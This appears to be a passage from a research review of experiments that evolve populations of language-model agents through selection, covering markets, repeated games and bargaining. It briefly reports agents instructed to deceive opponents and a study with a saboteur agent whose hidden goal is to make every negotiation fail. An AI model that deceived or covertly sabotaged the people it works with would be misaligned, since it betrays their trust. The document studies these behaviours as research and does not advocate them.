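| Condition | Accuracy in round 1 | Accuracy in round 25 | Tokens in round 1 | Tokens in round 25 |
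|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine for wrong answers | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Charge for tokens | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| No payments, random replacement | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

At the start, the average agent lost more than 200 a round in each market, so most prompts could not last long. An agent with 94% accuracy earns 70 a round in the first market.

### What happens without selection

The last row of the table is a control. No agent earned or paid anything, and each round replaced two randomly chosen agents with rewritten copies of other randomly chosen agents. Accuracy still rose by 29 points. The rise was not statistically significant with only ten runs, but a model that rewrites prompts may well tend to make them more careful, regardless of what the market rewards.

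The fines appear to have less effect, and the token charge more, when each market is compared with the control instead of with its own first round. From the first round to the last, the market with fines gained 57 points and the market with the token charge lost 27. In the last round, the market with fines was 27 points above the control and the market with the token charge was 57 points below it. Token use rose in the market with fines but did not end significantly above the control, so selection may not have contributed to the increase.

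Chance also eliminates lineages in a small population. In the control, an average of 6.7 of the 20 founding prompts still had descendants at the end, although no prompt had an advantage. In the market that charged for tokens, the whole population descended from a single founder in eight of ten runs, which never happened in the control. An earlier experiment by Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes (2024) had no such control. Over ten generations, cooperation rose among agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and fell among those built on GPT-4o, but as Pilgrim and colleagues point out, biased rewriting could have produced these changes.

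### Traits that move together

Accuracy collapsed in the second market, which charged for tokens but put no price on accuracy. Prompts that survived the token charge included "You are a silent calculator", and the model makes more mistakes when it writes out less of its working. Token use and accuracy are therefore what biologists call correlated traits, which change together because they share a cause. Their correlation was 0.82 across 1,751 agents and nearly as strong in the control (0.78), so it comes from the model and not from the market.

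Stubbornness could spread in the same way. If the instructions that keep an agent brief also made it less willing to revise an offer, a charge for tokens would favor stubborn agents even if being stubborn never won them a concession. The agents in this market could not have won concessions this way, because they never dealt with one another.

### Rigid and adaptable players

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models: Evidence from Evolutionary Game Theory*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) entered language models in repeated prisoner's dilemmas alongside ten classic strategies. Most of their tournaments began with two copies each of 12 players. Everyone played everyone else, and players that scored above average then gained copies at the expense of the rest. The models received the probability that a match would end after each round and the moves so far in the current match, but no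 information from earlier matches.

| Chance that the match ends after a round | Gemini 2.5 Flash: cooperation | Copies at the end | GPT-4o mini: cooperation | Copies at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85% | 2 | 88% | 3 |
| 25% | 77% | 2 | 87% | 2 |
| 75% | 2% | 16 | 96% | 0 |

GPT-4o mini played much the same way however long matches were likely to last, while Gemini adapted. GPT-4o mini did slightly better when matches were long and died out when they were short. When a match has a 75% chance of ending after each round, a partner usually has no time to reward cooperation. Rigid cooperation also gives a partner no reason to yield.

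Grim Trigger, a tougher fixed rule, did better with older language models. It cooperates until its partner defects once, then defects for the rest of the match. In the 10% tournament, it grew from two copies to five with the older models but stayed at two with newer ones. The winner with the newer models, at seven copies, was a program that guesses its opponent's strategy and best-responds to the guess. Opponents also couldn't see Grim Trigger's threat until they triggered it by defecting. The newer Gemini model tried defecting and averaged 21.9 points a match against Grim Trigger, compared with 37.7 against the more forgiving win-stay, lose-shift. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each of these conditions only once, so a difference of one copy means little.

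### Selection among attitudes

Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) came closer to selecting for toughness. Four language models each wrote strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, 25 for each of three attitudes (aggressive, cooperative and neutral). The same models turned the strategies into programs, which played matches of 1,000 rounds. Populations of 12 then evolved, with higher-scoring attitudes more likely to be copied, until only one attitude remained. Each condition had 500 runs.

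The models wrote in response to three kinds of prompt. The first described the game directly, the second had the model criticize and rewrite its first attempt, and the third disguised the game as something like a trade negotiation. The table shows five of the 12 combinations of model and prompt.

| Model and prompt | Aggressive player's score against a cooperative one | Cooperative player's score in that match | Score of two aggressive players | Aggression takes over from 4 in 12 | From 8 in 12 |
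|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, direct | 1.89 | 1.89 | 1.00 | 2% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, rewritten | 2.82 | 2.77 | 2.43 | 23% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, direct | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.23 | 2% | 24% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, disguised | 1.80 | 0.99 | 1.29 | 24% | 65% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, direct | 1.08 | 1.07 | 1.02 | 2% | 22% |

If attitudes made no difference to success, each would take over in proportion to its starting share, which is 33% of runs from 4 in 12 and 67% from 8 in 12. Aggression took over less often than this baseline in all 12 combinations. When attitudes started with equal shares, cooperation took over most often in ten of the 12.

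The reason is that cooperative strategies retaliated under the direct prompts, so an aggressive player earned hardly more than the player it attacked. Against other aggressive players, it earned about 1 point a round. Under the disguised and rewritten prompts, Gemini 2.5 Flash's aggressive strategies scored well above the cooperative ones they met, but even these did no better than chance.

Among the rewritten Claude strategies, those labeled aggressive survived more often partly because they had become much milder. Under the direct prompt, cooperative strategies cooperated 56 percentage points more often than aggressive ones, but after the rewriting the gap was 16 points. An experiment that selects among prompts labeled "stubborn" would also need to check how stubbornly the agents behave.

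When the simulation reversed each move with a probability of 10%, aggressive players starting in equal numbers took over more often than they did without these mistakes, in all 12 combinations. When they started as 8 in 12 players, they took over in 52% to 77% of runs, exceeding the 67% expected by chance in only three combinations. An accidental defection can set off retaliation between players who would otherwise cooperate, so mistakes remove part of their advantage.

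### Programs that read each other

In these tournaments, a player could learn its opponent's strategy only from the opponent's moves. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025), two agents built on the language model Kimi K2 each wrote a program to play ten rounds, and each program could read the other's code. Both agents then saw the code and the results and wrote new programs, ten times over. Some agents were told to maximize their payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to use deception where it helped.

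Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used the average payoffs from each pairing to calculate which type of agent would spread if types with above-average payoffs became more common. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, either the cooperative or the deceptive type could take over, depending on the starting mix. In the Coin Game, where players on a grid can pick up coins that belong to the other player, the plain payoff maximizers took over from every starting mix.

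Language models can read such code fairly well. The best model tested, o4-mini, correctly classified 88% of 239 strategies, with their descriptive names removed, by whether they would keep cooperating with an opponent that always cooperates. Yet the agents' programs examined their opponents' code most in the first of the ten contests and much less later, when the agents could rely on past results instead.

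Visible code bound an agent for only ten rounds here, although it seems an ideal way to commit. The lasting trait was the instruction behind the code, which the opponent could not see. A visible program that its author had to keep would be closer to Schelling's enforceable bet.

### How group size picks the winner

With more than two players, the result can depend on group size. In Willis and colleagues' simulation of 512 users, selfish instructions dominated in groups of 64 but were much less dominant in groups of four. One of their games doubles each contribution and divides it equally among the group, so a contributor gets back half of it in a group of four and about 3% in a group of 64. Small groups are also more likely to contain only one kind of user. If half of all users are group-minded, one in 16 groups of four consists entirely of them, but practically no group of 64 does. These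 uniformly group-minded groups earn a lot, and others copy their members.

Across the three games, the group-minded share ended at 40%, 18% and 56% in groups of four, and at no more than 19% in groups of 64. Random changes of attitude were equally likely in either direction, so without selection each attitude would average 50%. The assistants' programs could react to how many others had cooperated, but not to who they were, so none could earn a reputation.

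*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) found that the winner changed with the size of the surrounding population, even though the group always had six members. Each player starts with 40 units and can contribute 0, 2 or 4 to a pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool falls short of 120 units, there is a known probability that everyone loses their remaining units. A fair share is 2 units per round, or 20 in total.

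If five players pay their fair share and the sixth does the same until the last round, when it pays nothing, the pool reaches 118 and misses the target. At a 90% risk, the sixth player keeps 2.2 on average and the others keep 2 each. The sixth player does better than the rest of its group, but players in a group of six fair players keep 20 each. The table compares one player who skips the last payment with the average fair player when groups form at random.

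| Size of population | Holds back, 90% risk | Fair, 90% risk | Holds back, 10% risk | Fair, 10% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2.2 | 2.0 | 19.8 | 18.0 |
| 7 | 2.2 | 5.0 | 19.8 | 18.3 |
| 30 | 2.2 | 16.9 | 19.8 | 19.7 |

Huynh and colleagues found this pattern with five real models. They measured what the models earned in mixed groups and calculated which would prevail if agents copied higher earners. In a population of six, selection favored Qwen3-235B, which usually skipped its last payment. In a population of 30, Qwen prevailed only at a 10% risk. At risks of 50% and 90%, selection favored Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which almost always paid exactly 2. The switch from Qwen to Gemini came at a population of seven or eight. Selecting for Qwen made groups less likely to reach the target. At a 90% risk in the population of six, they reached it in 47% of games, compared with 76% if models had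 been chosen at random.

Gemini won with a fixed habit, but it had no commitment advantage because its success did not depend on making others give way. Qwen could not have had one either, because it held back in the last round, when nobody could pay more to make up the shortfall. Grok 4.20 often gave away most of its 40 units, and this visible habit changed the other players' behavior at Grok's expense. As the number of Grok players in a group rose, most other models paid less, and GPT-5.6 Luna cut its total to 10.5 in groups with five of them.

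These winners also changed in some cases when Huynh and colleagues removed a model or weakened selection. In a 2026 experiment by Luis Celiktemel and others, which Huynh and colleagues cite, prompts collapsed into defection when selection acted on individuals but stayed cooperative when it acted on groups.

### An agent that rewrites its own rules

Bargaining is a closer parallel to the stubborn players of the reputation models. Fu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agentic Workflows via Semantic Decomposition of Complex Tasks*, entered an agent in a competition with separate games of bargaining, negotiation and persuasion. The agent followed a program that stayed fixed during each game. Between games, the language model GPT-5.5 used the game records to revise the program, testing proposed changes on old games or in limited play. After 725 recorded versions, the agent ranked first.

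Its final bargaining program asked for 55% of the sum in all 63 recorded situations where its opening rule applied. Before the last round, it also refused any offer that left it 10% or less. In the separate negotiation game, the program came to remember opponents from one game to the next. The competition rated players by their own payoff compared with others in the same role, so a smaller total did not by itself lower a tough player's rating.

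Other revisions made the agent more willing to yield. In one case, an opponent had repeatedly rejected an equal split and kept offering 45.2%. An earlier version of the agent would have refused again, but the revised version accepted, so the opponent gained by holding firm. This is a small example of an adaptive counterpart rewarding stubbornness, though the opponent may have been a program with a fixed rule.

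The record doesn't show which changes raised the agent's rating. Its negotiation rating fell from 2,923 to 1,844 before recovering to 2,762, and several bargaining rules were adopted and later dropped. The process also revised a single agent, whereas the other experiments let types compete for shares of a population.

Training can also make an agent bargain too hard. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a buyer built on the model Qwen3-30B at first opened by offering nearly its whole budget. Within 12 rounds of training, it learned to open much lower. Over the next eight rounds, sellers resisted, and the share of negotiations that ended in a deal fell to its lowest point in the run. *EvoEmo* (2025) instead evolved a population of rules for when a buyer should change its emotional tone. The resulting buyers saved more money and closed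 more deals against other language models, but the rules affected much besides toughness, so toughness alone may not explain the gains.

### Combinations still to be tested

| Experiment | Could opponents adapt? | Could they remember earlier encounters? | Could they leave? | Trait closest to stubbornness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* | No opponents | No | No | None |
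| Payne and Alloui-Cros | Yes, within a match | No | No | Rigid play, not varied separately |
| Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner | Yes, by writing new programs | Yes, with the same opponent | No | None |
| Willis and colleagues | Yes, by preset rules | No | No | Selfishness |
| Zúñiga Bolívar | Yes, by preset rules | No | No | Aggression |
| Huynh and colleagues | Yes, within a game | No | No | Fixed contributions, not varied separately |
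| Fu and colleagues | Yes, if their programs allowed it | The agent could, in negotiation | The agent could, in negotiation | Firm demands, not varied separately |

None of these experiments copies agents according to their results while varying only how readily they give way. Those with aggressive and selfish strategies come closest, but a selfish strategy can still back down when its partner resists. None of the experiments varies confidence either, for example by giving some agents an inflated view of their own bargaining position and testing whether that error spreads as the more successful agents are copied.

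*Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) combines memory with tough bargaining, but has no selection. Five agents negotiated 20 times, rated one another after each negotiation and carried the ratings into the next. One agent had the hidden goal of making every negotiation fail. In the main setting, two of the honest agents had instructions to bargain hard, and without trust ratings they rejected 72% to 81% of the proposals that met their own minimum.

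Hard bargaining could damage an honest agent's reputation. When Gemini 2.5 Flash agents scored each other by a fixed list of criteria, most of their votes on proposals from distrusted agents involved honest hard bargainers rather than the saboteur. In general, agents accepted satisfactory proposals from trusted parties 9 to 40 percentage points more often than from distrusted ones. A hard bargainer might therefore win better terms in one negotiation and find less support in the next. Sarker and colleagues never copied the more successful agents, so their experiment can't show which effect would prevail.

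The largest gap is that none of these experiments lets agents refuse a partner and look for another, although a stubborn bargainer's prospects depend heavily on how easily others can do so. A direct test could start with two prompts that demand the same share and differ only in whether the agent may lower it. The experimenters would vary whether partners can see the agent's record and whether they can leave. They would also include a control with random replacement, because a model that rewrites prompts might make them softer or harder even without selection.
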